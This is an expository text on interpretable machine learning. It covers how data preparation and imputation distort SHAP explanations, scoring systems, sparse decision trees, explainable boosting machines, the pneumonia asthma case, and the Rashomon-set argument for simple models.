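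*Combining variables* can make an explanation easier to read, but it can also hide information. One total of past abuse referrals is easier to take in than separate counts for physical, sexual and emotional abuse. But if the team adds the counts before training, the model can no longer treat the three differently. If it trains on separate counts and adds only their contributions for display, the model keeps the detail, but contributions of +5 and −5 will appear as zero. Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit this, for instance by including race in a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors" in a model that predicts reoffending.

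*Principal component analysis* (PCA) replaces the features with weighted mixtures of them, so that a few columns capture most of the variation. For example, one forest patch has a first component of −1.965, a number with no everyday meaning. If the model is a weighted sum, algebra can rewrite it in terms of the original features. When a component equals 0.6 × income + 0.8 × savings and adds 5 points per unit to the score, each unit of income adds 3 points and each unit of savings adds 4. This does not work for a decision tree that tests whether the component exceeds 1.2, because many combinations of income and savings give the same result. A team that wants a readable tree should leave out PCA.

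The team can make the reversals above only if it has also kept the average, the standard deviation, the bin boundaries and the original values. If it saves only the prepared table, it may find months later that it cannot translate an explanation back.

### Missing values

Most models need a number in every cell, so developers often fill the gaps, a step known as *imputation*. The simplest method inserts the average. SHAP, a popular explanation method, divides among the features the difference between a person's score and the average score. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a one-feature linear model, SHAP gives a value filled in this way a contribution of exactly zero, because the value equals the average. A loan applicant who left the income box empty would read that income made no difference, when the lender did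 not know their income.

More sophisticated imputation does not reliably solve this. Vo and colleagues deleted between 20% and 80% of the values in complete datasets, filled them in by several methods, and compared the resulting SHAP contributions with those from the complete data. With 80% of the values missing from data on Californian house prices, filling the gaps with averages gave a slightly lower prediction error than DIMV, a method that estimates each missing value from correlated features (0.243 against 0.260). But the error in the SHAP contributions was nearly twice as large with averages as with DIMV (0.136 against 0.073). A team that chooses an imputation method by predictive accuracy alone may therefore choose one that distorts the explanations.

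Vo and colleagues also report large distortions when XGBoost, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence, handled the missing values itself. That result is less informative because the benchmark was a linear regression, so some of the difference probably reflects the change of model.

Imputing missing values can also make an interpretable model harder to interpret. An *additive model* sums a separate contribution from each feature, so a person can inspect each contribution on its own curve. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, describe a case where software estimates a missing third feature as the first plus twice the second. The third feature's curve then depends on the other two features, so a person can no longer interpret it by itself.

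Their alternative, M-GAM, makes missingness an explicit part of the score:

score = starting value + a curve for each known feature + a fixed amount for each missing feature + adjustments to the other curves

A refusal letter could then include "income not stated, −8 points". The model might also give more weight to years in a job when income is missing, which would appear as a second version of the job curve. The fixed amount can differ by reason, so "applicant declined to answer" and "employer did not reply" can deduct different numbers of points. McTavish and colleagues also prove that filling every gap with the correct value can make predictions worse, because whether a value is missing may itself be informative.

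The difficulty is the number of possible terms. A model with 20 features has 40 terms if each feature gets one missingness term, and 420 if each missing value can also adjust the effect of every other feature. M-GAM penalizes each term it keeps, so it leaves most of them out. In tests, it was at least as accurate as earlier methods and used far fewer terms.

Clinicians seem to favour models that handle missing values directly. *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (2024) reports a survey in which clinicians gave priority to observed data and medical intuition, and it recommends such models over complex imputation.

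A model's term for missing data can mislead even when it is easy to read. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) trained an explainable boosting machine (EBM) to predict deaths from pneumonia. An EBM is an additive model whose curves are built from many small decision trees. The heart-rate curve added 0.22 to the risk of patients with a normal heart rate (38 to 125 beats per minute) and subtracted 0.04 from the risk of patients with a heart rate of zero.

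The explanation was in the hospital's records, which had no heart rate for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had not written down normal readings. The data coded these missing values as zero. No patient had a recorded value between 38 and 125, so the model had only interpolated between dangerously low and dangerously high rates. It would predict well as long as staff continued to leave out normal readings. But if a new monitor began to record every pulse, a healthy reading of 80 would raise a patient's estimated odds of death by about 30% compared with a blank.

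The curve revealed the problem, which earlier users of the data had not noticed. Chen and colleagues could also correct it by hand, lowering that stretch of the curve to the level for missing values, but they had to assume that the patients without readings were spread evenly across the normal range. Their example suggests that the missing birth dates in Colorado may also have reflected how staff kept records rather than how safe the child was.

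### How much can preparation change an explanation?

Two recent studies measured the effect of binning age. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, used census data from Virginia to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They trained XGBoost models on exact and binned ages and compared the SHAP contributions. For some people, binning moved age by as many as 20 places in the feature ranking. Part of this shift is legitimate, since a model given only coarse ages may actually rely on age less.

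Their other experiment is more worrying because the model stayed the same. Hwang and colleagues imagined a company that wants to hide its use of age from an auditor. The company changes only the data given to the explanation method, using a search program to choose the bin boundaries that make age look least important. The explanations still pointed to the model's original decision for at least 88% of people. Similarly, merging White and Black people into one group brought the apparent importance of race close to zero in a dataset on public health insurance.

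Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on 1994 US census data. SHAP's usual estimate involves random sampling and varies slightly between runs, so Patel first measured that variation, a control that such studies often lack. The study then rounded people's ages into 3, 5 or 10 groups before giving them to the unchanged model.

The model's measured quality hardly changed. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst, and at most 5.8% of predictions changed category. Yet for between 45% and 94% of the 120 people examined, the contribution of age changed greatly while the predicted category stayed the same. With the coarsest equal-width groups, the typical change was 59 times the variation from rerunning SHAP. LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, varies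 much more between runs, and the change exceeded that variation in only two of six conditions.

The ranking of features barely changed in Patel's study, which seems to contradict Hwang and colleagues. Differences in study design probably explain this. The move of 20 places was the largest in the Virginia data, while Patel reports medians. The Virginia data also had only eight features, so a feature could move 20 places only if each one-hot column was counted separately. Patel kept every category as a single feature. Explanations may therefore be fairly reliable for someone who wants to know the three main reasons for a decision, but not for someone who wants to know how much age counted.

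Patel also proves that after ages are rounded, SHAP's contributions are exactly those of the original model for a person with the rounded age, compared with other people whose ages are also rounded. The explanation is therefore correct for slightly different data. An auditor needs to know which version of the data the explanation method received, and testing prediction accuracy will not reveal it. In a points table, the bins are part of the published model, so anyone can see that the model treats ages 30 to 39 alike.

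### Labels, proxies and the choice of data

An organisation makes some of these choices before it has any data. The ICO's *Task 2*, the part of the British guidance that covers collecting and preparing data, advises teams to limit feature engineering that turns plain inputs such as age or location into abstract ones. If a project needs unstructured data or data with very many interacting variables, the team should justify the need in writing and note the effect on explanations. This applies especially to text and images, which have no ready-made features like age.

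The ICO also wants people who label training data to record their reasons. A radiologist would write "this x-ray contains a tumour because…" instead of only "tumour". When the system later flags a new image, staff can look up the most similar training images and use the recorded reasons in their explanation.

Labels with reasons give a team something to check the model against, but writing a sentence takes longer than ticking a box. For a hundred thousand scans, the difference could decide whether the project is affordable. The radiologists' reasons also do not prove that the model relies on the same evidence. If a radiologist noted an irregular edge but the network responded to a mark left by a particular scanner, an explanation that cited the edge would be plausible but false.

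To improve fairness, the ICO suggests reweighting the data or removing features that reflect past discrimination, along with proxies such as postcodes. Removing a proxy can also remove legitimate information. For example, a home insurer that deletes postcodes loses a good indicator of flood risk. It could replace them with the measured flood risk at each address, which is easier to explain and probably a weaker proxy, though the insurer would have to test that.

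Restricting a model to features that people already find meaningful can also exclude unexpected patterns, as Zytek and colleagues acknowledge. The effect on performance can be small. A second forest that Patel trained on binned ages scored 0.9126, against 0.9138 for the original. But age is only one of twelve features in one dataset, so this result gives little idea of how much the score would fall if all of them were simplified. Training a black-box model for comparison can help the team find useful features it left out.

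### Provenance records

An organisation can give a data explanation only if it has documented its data sources, the original purpose of collection and any repairs to the data, as the ICO recommends. For individual decisions, the ICO describes PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard vocabulary for such records.

PROV has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a document or a value. An *activity* is something that happens to entities, and an *agent* is a person, organisation or program with responsibility. Links connect them. For the applicant with three missed payments, a short trace might look like this:

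- Late-payment records 956 to 958 (entities) → attributed to → phone company (agent)
- Credit report (entity) → derived from → records 956 to 958
- Credit report → generated by → file search (activity) → associated with → credit agency (agent)
- "Missed payments: 3" (entity) → derived from → credit report
- Refusal (entity) → derived from → "Missed payments: 3"
- Refusal → generated by → scoring (activity) → associated with → lender (agent)

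A program can start at the refusal and follow the links back to the phone company. If the applicant never had a contract with that company, the trace shows whom to contact. The same format can record that software estimated an income figure or grouped ages into bins. The explanations that Hwang and colleagues manipulated lacked this information.

The team has to decide early what to log. Huynh and colleagues had to go back and revise earlier work 13 times while building their explanation service, sometimes because the trace lacked a fact needed for a sentence. The credit card case took about 6.5 hours per sentence, more than three times as long as the school case, although the 6.5 hours include some of the time spent building the shared software.

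The trace still does not show the model's own reasoning, and the ICO notes that nobody had yet built explanations of a model itself from provenance. People writing the explanations can easily overlook this limit. In one of Huynh and colleagues' templates, applicants read that particular records "impacted" their credit score, but the query behind it only finds records from which the decision derived, so it would also list a record that the model gave no weight. With a points table, the lender can check the wording, because the table shows that each of the three missed payments lowered the score by 15 points.

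## Which models are interpretable, and how do they work?

The lender's points table belongs to one of several families of models that people can read directly. For data in tables, the main families are linear models, integer scoring systems, decision trees, nearest-case methods, symbolic regression and additive models. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe most interpretable models as solutions to one kind of problem, in which a computer looks for the model with the smallest value of

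average error on past cases + C × penalty for complexity

The penalty might count the features in a linear model or the leaves of a decision tree. The number C sets how much extra error a team will accept for a simpler model. Teams can also impose fixed rules, such as allowing only whole numbers. The right penalty depends on the field, since a nurse who must memorise a score needs a much shorter model than an analyst who can read it on a screen.

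### Following a whole model and understanding its parts

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *simulatable* for models that a person can inspect as a whole and calculate by hand, such as the points table. An additive model with 40 curves is not simulatable, because nobody can keep 40 curves in mind. It is still *decomposable*, meaning that a person can study the curve for age without looking at the other 39.

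An auditor who wants to know whether a lender penalises older applicants needs only the model's age curve, so a decomposable model is enough. A doctor at a bedside without a computer needs a simulatable model. Whether a model is simulatable depends on its size as much as its family. A linear model with five weights is simulatable, while one with 461, like the Colorado child protection model, is only decomposable.

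In the formulas below, E[y] is the expected outcome, b is a starting value, x_j is a person's value for feature j, and Σ means "add up over all features". The function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the features' contributions can be added.

| Family | Formula | How a person reads it | When it stops being readable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear or logistic regression | g(E[y]) = b + Σ w_j x_j | Multiply each value by its weight and add | Dozens of weights, or features that overlap |
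| Integer scoring system | Σ points_j x_j, compared with a threshold | Add small whole numbers | More rows than a person can remember |
| Decision tree | Nested yes-or-no questions with a prediction at each end | Follow one path | Many branches, even if each path is short |
| Nearest cases | Average outcome of the k most similar past cases | Compare the person with those cases | Many features, so that similarity is hard to judge |
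| Symbolic regression | A short equation that a search program finds | Read the equation | Functions nested inside other functions |
| Additive model | g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_j(x_j), sometimes with pairs | Look up each curve and add | Hundreds of curves, or many pairs that share a feature |

### Linear and logistic regression

To fit a linear regression, a computer chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors on past cases. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults, *logistic regression* uses the same kind of weighted sum to predict the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the outcome. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and −2.2 gives about 10%. Adding 1 to the sum multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

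Ordinary regression gives some weight to every feature. The lasso, the method behind the Colorado model, removes unhelpful features by adding a penalty of C × Σ |w_j|. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) points out that a lasso model can select a few prognostic factors from a very large number of gene measurements. But the penalty depends on the size of the weights, so it also shrinks the weights of useful features. A very short model requires a high penalty, which Rudin and colleagues warn badly distorts the remaining weights.

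### Integer scoring systems

A scoring system is a linear model with a few small whole-number weights. Ustun and colleagues published this one for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, in 2016:

| Condition | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
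| Female | −6 |

A patient with a total above 1 screens positive and may then need a test at a clinic. A woman of 64 with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 33 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she screens positive. With normal blood pressure, she would score 0 and screen negative.

The table also shows how the score treats men and women differently. A man screens positive if he meets any one of the first three conditions. A woman must meet at least two of these: being 60 or over, having high blood pressure, and having a body mass index of 40 or over. A doctor who thinks this is too strict for women can see which row to question.

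Making such a table by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights can ruin the predictions. For example, twenty features with a weight of 0.25 each can together add 5 points, almost as much as one feature with a weight of 5.3, but rounding sets all twenty weights to zero. SLIM, the method used to make the sleep apnoea score, instead searches directly for whole-number points that give few errors in a table with few rows. RiskSLIM does the same for *risk scores*, whose totals convert to probabilities, so a total of 1 point might mean a probability of 15%, and 2 points 33%.

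In 2021, according to Rudin and colleagues, RiskSLIM took up to an hour on data with a few thousand cases and tens of features, which is slow for a team that wants to adjust a rule and try again. FasterRisk, which Liu and colleagues published in 2022, is faster but doesn't guarantee finding the best possible score. It first finds good short models with decimal weights, then rescales the weights so that rounding them loses less information.

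Hospitals use a RiskSLIM score called 2HELPS2B to judge the risk of seizures in critically ill patients. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it on 670 recordings of brain activity from an intensive care unit in Taiwan.

### Optimal sparse decision trees

A points table can't easily represent a rule such as "income matters only for renters", because a given income adds the same points to every applicant's score. A decision tree can first split applicants by whether they rent, and then use income only on the branch for renters.

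Standard tree-building software such as CART works from the top down. It picks the question that best separates the cases, repeats this within each branch, and later removes branches that add little. It never goes back to replace a poor early question, so it may need many later questions to make up for one. Methods such as GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) search for the best complete tree instead, minimising

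share of cases misclassified + C × number of leaves

where a *leaf* is an end point of the tree. With 10,000 past loans and C = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than 100 errors.

There are far too many possible trees to try one by one. GOSDT calculates the best result that any tree beginning with certain questions could achieve. If it has already found a better tree, it discards all the trees that begin with those questions without examining them. On Monk 2, a small benchmark dataset, CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.4% of test cases correctly, while GOSDT's tree had 9 leaves and classified 73.2% correctly. This is one example, chosen by researchers who helped develop GOSDT, but it shows that a tree can be both larger and less accurate than necessary.

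The main drawback is computing time. Billa and colleagues found that GOSDT took up to a hundred times as long to train as ordinary trees. Numerical features make the search harder because the program must first turn each one into many yes-or-no questions, such as "over 30?" and "over 31?" for age. If a team keeps only a few of these cut-offs to save time, it may miss the best one.

### Nearest cases and symbolic regression

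A nearest-case method stores past cases and predicts the average outcome of the k cases most similar to the new one. If four of the five most similar borrowers repaid, the predicted chance of repayment is 80%. The method requires no training beyond choosing k and a measure of similarity.

The explanation is the five cases themselves. Bektaş and Gönen think this kind of reasoning suits clinicians, who often compare a patient with earlier ones. Some neural networks apply it to images. This reasoning suits lending less well, since a bank can hardly show an applicant five other people's files. The measure of similarity can also hide a judgement. If it uses raw numbers, a £500 difference in income outweighs a difference of three missed payments. Rescaling the features prevents this, but someone then has to decide how many pounds count as much as one missed payment.

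*Symbolic regression* searches for an equation without fixing its form in advance. A program such as PySR starts with many random formulas, keeps those that fit the data best, and repeatedly alters and combines them, penalizing longer ones. The result might be "risk = 0.4 × debt / income − 0.02 × years in job". Such an equation can contain a ratio, which a points table can use only if somebody has already made it a feature.

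A short equation can still be hard to read. Few people could tell from log(income + sin(exp(age))), for example, whether being a year older helps. Too strong a preference for short equations can also make a model too simple. Billa and colleagues found that PySR kept choosing very simple equations even on large datasets, which could have supported more detail.

### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

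An additive model replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve. In a linear model, every additional year of age has the same effect, while an additive model's age curve can stay flat until 50 and then rise. The computer stores each curve as a lookup table and makes a prediction by looking up one number per feature and adding them.

An EBM learns these curves slowly. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe Microsoft's open-source version, and *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) goes through a single round of training. Suppose 10% of a lender's past borrowers defaulted, but 40% of those with two or more missed payments did. In simplified form, the training runs as follows:

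1. The program sorts each feature's values into bins and starts with flat curves, so it predicts 10% for everyone.
2. It fits a very small decision tree to the errors, using only missed payments. The prediction is 0.30 too low for borrowers with two or more, and about 0.03 too high for the rest.
3. It multiplies these corrections by a small learning rate, such as 0.01, and adds the results (+0.003 and −0.0003) to the curve for missed payments.
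4. It does the same for income, using the errors that remain, and then for every other feature. After the last feature it returns to the first and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times.
5. It checks which pairs of features would best explain the errors still left, and adds a term for each of the most useful pairs.

The program also trains many versions of the model on different samples of the data and averages their curves (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*). The chart can show wide error bars where the versions disagree.

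Ordinary boosting lets each new tree use whichever feature helps most, and a deeper tree can combine several features. An EBM uses one feature at a time, so the program can add all the trees for missed payments into a single curve. Because each step is small, the order of the features hardly matters.

A pair term is a surface instead of a curve, and charts usually show it as a heat map. A model might include one for age and income if a low income predicts default only among younger borrowers. Pair terms improve the predictions but make the model harder to read, because the effect of age is now split between the age curve and the surface.

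### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. High-risk patients would be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) reports that neural networks gave the best predictions, with a ROC-AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

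Another method in the project produced readable rules, including the misleading one described earlier, that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The hospitals needed to know how asthma patients would fare without intensive care, but the records showed how they fared after receiving it.

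The researchers knew several ways to correct how the neural network treated asthma, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They still decided against using it, because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern for asthma but let them change the asthma weight by hand.

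About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model of the kind that EBMs implement. They used records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 features and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. Each term raises or lowers the log-odds of death. The starting value is −2.2, a risk of about 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the other terms sum to zero, the total is about −0.85, a risk of about 30%.

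The asthma term was again negative, as were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these two also reflected earlier and more aggressive treatment. The 1990s team had not noticed either pattern. In the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana explains that the earlier rules did not cover chest pain or heart disease, and that the old neural network had probably learned about them too. These two terms are better evidence for readable models than the asthma term, because by 2015 everyone involved knew to look for asthma.

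Caruana and colleagues write that an expert can set the term to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the prediction, or redraw it above zero, so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero across the patients, so removing one doesn't shift the predictions up or down overall.

Editing the finished model is also safer than deleting the asthma column and retraining. A retrained model could learn part of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing, and it would then still underestimate the danger for many of the same people.

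It is harder to decide how far above zero to draw the new term. A doctor has to estimate this because the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. The edited model may also do slightly worse on test records from the same hospitals, because those records contain the same misleading pattern. A team that chose its model by test accuracy alone would then go back to the unedited one. Caruana and colleagues did not report a trial of the edited model with new patients, so the study shows that people can find and remove such patterns, but not how many they would miss.

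### Monotonic constraints

If experts know the direction of an effect in advance, they can require it before training. A *monotonic constraint* allows a prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases. One way to impose it, which Rudin and colleagues describe, is to build the curve from steps:

f(x) = c₁ [x > t₁] + c₂ [x > t₂] + …

Each bracket equals 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise. If no c value is negative, the curve never falls.

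Suppose a lender's data would give deductions of 15, 30, 45 and 38 points for one, two, three and four missed payments. The smaller deduction for four could come from a few borrowers who happened to repay. With these deductions, an applicant with three missed payments would score better after missing a fourth. A constraint can prevent this by requiring the deduction for four missed payments to be at least as large as the deduction for three.

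Constraints would only partly have solved the asthma problem. A rule that asthma must never lower the risk would probably have left the term at zero, because the value that best fits the data is negative, and an expert would still have had to supply a positive one. Some features should not have a constraint. In the pneumonia model, both low body temperatures and high fevers raised the risk, so a curve that could only rise would have been wrong for low temperatures.

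Pairwise terms can also violate a constraint on the direction of a feature's effect. The curve for missed payments may rise steadily while, for some applicants, the surface for missed payments and age falls as missed payments increase. To guarantee the direction for everyone, the team has to constrain the surfaces too, or leave missed payments out of all pairs.

### Effects that vary by region of the data

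A recent extension replaces the surfaces with additional curves. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces Conditionally Additive Local Models (CALMs), which can give one feature several curves and use simple conditions to choose between them. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. The formula is

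g(E[y]) = b + Σ f_j^(r)(x_j)

where r is the region that the person or case falls into, according to its other features. Each feature has its own regions, so humidity can keep a single curve even though the hour has two.

To find the regions, the program first trains a black-box model, such as XGBoost or a tabular foundation model (a large network already trained on many other tables). It looks for features whose effect in that model depends on other features, and grows a small tree for each one to separate the different effects. It keeps only the trees that help most to reproduce the black box's predictions. Finally, it fits the curves to the original data, so later predictions don't use the black box. By default, each tree has at most two levels, so each feature can have up to four curves.

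A CALM keeps one clear contribution per feature, unlike a model with feature pairs. The rental model with pairs spreads the effect of the hour over a curve and seven surfaces, so there is no single number for what 8 am adds. But a CALM is somewhat harder to read than a plain additive model, because readers have to check which curve applies and some changes have effects that the curve does not show.

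Temperature, for example, has one curve for the hours up to 6 am and another from 7 am. Moving from 6 to 7 am therefore changes the contribution of temperature as well as that of the hour. The year's contribution also changes, and together these two hidden changes add between 36 and 334 rentals. The chart marks the jump with a dotted line and shows its direction with an arrow, but readers cannot work out its exact size from the hour's curves alone. An applicant who wanted to know how another year in their job would affect a loan model's prediction could face the same problem.

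In an online study, 25 people answered questions about how the rental predictions change with the hour. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% with the heat maps of a model with pairs. Everyone saw the two models in the same order, so practice may explain part of the difference. Even with CALM's curves, people got almost half the answers wrong, although 13 of them described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning.

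The regions are fairly stable. The researchers trained the model five times on different parts of the data, and for 77% of features, either all five versions split the feature or none did.

### Correlated features

Suppose a lender has two records of the same missed payments, x₁ from its own files and x₂ from a credit agency. If the two always agree, these three penalties are identical for every applicant:

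2x₁  x₁ + x₂  5x₁ − 3x₂

When two features nearly agree, the data give little reason to prefer one way of dividing the effect between them over another, though the resulting models can look very different. In one version of a credit model, for example, missed payments in the credit agency's file appear to help the applicant. The lasso tends to keep one of the two features and drop the other, so a feature's absence does not show that it is unrelated to the outcome. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) tends to divide the effect between them, which can make both look less important than they are.

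In *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, Charran and Das Mahapatra (2023) note that redundant features can cause EBMs to include false interactions between pairs of features, and that one feature can dominate all the pairs. They propose a feature selection method that reduces both problems.

When a model's terms overlap, an explanation that lists them separately can understate their combined effect. A second model from Caruana and colleagues predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient, the four largest terms were the number of hospital stays ever and in the past 12, 6 and 3 months, which added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to the log-odds. Each looks modest, but together they triple the odds, and all four count some of the same stays. Adding them up under one heading, as the Colorado researchers did with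 their overlapping age entries, would give a more accurate impression.

### Reading a predictive model as a causal one

The asthma term accurately described the data, but using it to guide treatment would have been dangerous. People can make the same mistake with any predictive model, but a clear curve or equation makes it tempting because it looks like a description of how the world works.

*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) tested this with a simulated factory in which the true causes were known. Larger production batches needed both more workers and more energy, but the number of workers had no effect on energy use. The study trained models on 8,000 batches with all available features. On new batches, the additive model's total error was 0.2% of energy use, and the symbolic equation's was 0.7%.

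The study then tested predictions of how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units. The error rose to 10% for the additive model and 42% for the equation. The equation used the number of workers in place of batch size, since the two normally rise together, so changing the batch size did not change its prediction. Anyone who read the equation as a description of the factory might have wrongly concluded that using fewer workers would save energy.

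Versions of the same two models that followed the true diagram of causes had errors of 0.4% and 0.3% on the same question. These are best-case results, because nobody has a perfect diagram of a real business. On four benchmark datasets, the causal version of the additive model reduced the error only from 112% to 105%, still far too high to be useful.

The points table of a loan-scoring model shows that an applicant with one fewer missed payment would have scored 15 points more, but it cannot prove that the applicant would have been more likely to repay. Missed payments may simply be a sign of an unstable income, which would stay the same.

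### Models too long to follow

The hospital readmission model had 4,456 terms. For each patient, Caruana and colleagues sorted them by how much they raised the risk and showed the top six. The patient with the many hospital stays had a 93% predicted chance of readmission, against an average of 9%. The list reports the six terms accurately, but together they account for less than a third of that difference on the log-odds scale, so most of the reason for the prediction is in terms the list omits.

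A decision tree or rule list can be easy to follow for one person's case but hard to understand as a whole. A tree with six levels of questions can have 64 leaves. An applicant reaches one of them by answering six questions, but an auditor who wants to know how the tree treats renters may have to check dozens of paths. In a list of "if … otherwise if …" rules, the twentieth rule applies only to people who matched none of the first nineteen, so nobody can interpret it without reading those first.

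Shortening a model does not always make it clearer. Rudin and colleagues note that people distrust very simple accounts of complicated matters. For loan decisions, they suggest dividing the model into several small ones, such as one for the length of a person's credit history and another for past defaults, and combining their results. A rejected applicant could then read only the part that caused the refusal.

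## How much accuracy does an interpretable model cost?

A lender that replaces a thousand trees with a points table may make more wrong decisions. Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, give this cost an exact definition. A team picks a measure of complexity, such as the number of features in a linear model, and looks for the most accurate model within a limit:

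minimise c(m) subject to L(m) ≤ ℓ

Here c(m) is the error of model m, L(m) is its complexity and ℓ is the limit. The accuracy lost to the limit is the extra error compared with having no limit. In one of their examples, a linear model estimates a child's age from height and weight. Its mean squared error is 2.04 with neither feature and 0.25 with both. Their figures imply an error of about 0.42 for the best model using height alone, so a limit of one feature adds 0.17 to the error.

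The loss in accuracy depends on the data and on the models a team is willing to consider. Researchers disagree about how large it usually is for tabular data about people.

### Rudin's claim

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She writes that when structured data has meaningful features and is properly prepared, deep networks, boosted trees and random forests often predict no better than logistic regression or a short list of if-then rules. She criticises a widely copied chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart isn't based on data, and its axes have no units.

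Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a secret commercial model with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. CORELS, a program that searches for the best list of if-then rules, produced a model with three rules about age and past crimes, and Rudin reports that this model is as accurate as COMPAS. Other comparisons she cites found that standard machine learning tools also did no better than interpretable ones for many types of crime, which suggests that the result is not just due to COMPAS being a poor black box.

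The shorter model also gives clerks fewer chances to make data-entry errors. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A comparison on clean research data would not show this advantage.

Rudin's other main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding errors and false assumptions in the data, and preparing the data again. In the end, the most accurate models were short and had meaningful features. Benchmarks cannot show the gains from revising the data, because they test every method on the same prepared data.

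Both examples come from work that Rudin took part in or promotes. She accepts that some high-stakes application might need a black box, though she had not encountered one. She and others developed a theory to argue that her experience is typical.

### The Rashomon set

In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title for a common situation in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) states the standard definition of the *Rashomon set*:

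R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

The *Rashomon set* contains every model f in a family F whose expected error L(f) is at most θ higher than L(f*), where f* is the best model in the family and θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the best points table misclassifies 15% of applicants and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every points table that misclassifies 16% or fewer. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the family that belongs to the set.

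A large set probably contains a simple model. Suppose the best table deducts 14.7 points for each missed payment and adds 2.3 for each year at one address, and the set includes every table whose weights are within half a point of these. Rounding changes a weight by at most half a point, so the table with weights of 15 and 2 must be in the set. If the set included only tables with weights within a tenth of a point, it would contain no whole-number table, and rounding would reduce accuracy by more than the allowed margin.

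*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives the general argument that a large Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one, is likely to contain simple models. A large set is likely to contain at least one *ball*, which is a model and all the models within some distance of it. If the simple models are spread densely enough among the complex ones, every ball of that size contains a simple model. The more separate balls fit into the set, the more simple models it must contain. The argument fails if no simple model comes close to the complex ones, however large the set.

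Analysts can rarely measure the size of the set of nearly equally accurate models directly, but similar performance across machine learning methods is an easily checked sign that the set is large. In the experiments in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), most methods performed similarly when the set was large, and accurate interpretable models existed in those cases. The paper therefore recommends running several standard methods first. If they score about the same, the slower search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed.

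### Why noisy data favour simple models

Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical records, and 80 of them repay. No model that uses only those records can be right about more than 80 applicants, because nothing in the records distinguishes those who repay from those who don't. Much of the data on lending, health and crime is noisy in this way. Making a model more complex cannot remove the noise, and it can lead the model to fit chance patterns in the training data.

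Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace how noise leads to a larger Rashomon ratio:

1. Random outcomes make a model's measured error vary more from one sample of data to the next.
2. A very flexible family then does worse on new cases than on its training data.
3. An analyst who tests on held-out data notices this and chooses a simpler family.
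4. In the simpler family, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best.

The third step depends on what analysts do, so the result describes normal good practice, not a law about data. Semenova and colleagues also give reasons why the models in the set tend to disagree more about individual cases as noise increases. For example, two equally accurate loan models may refuse different people.

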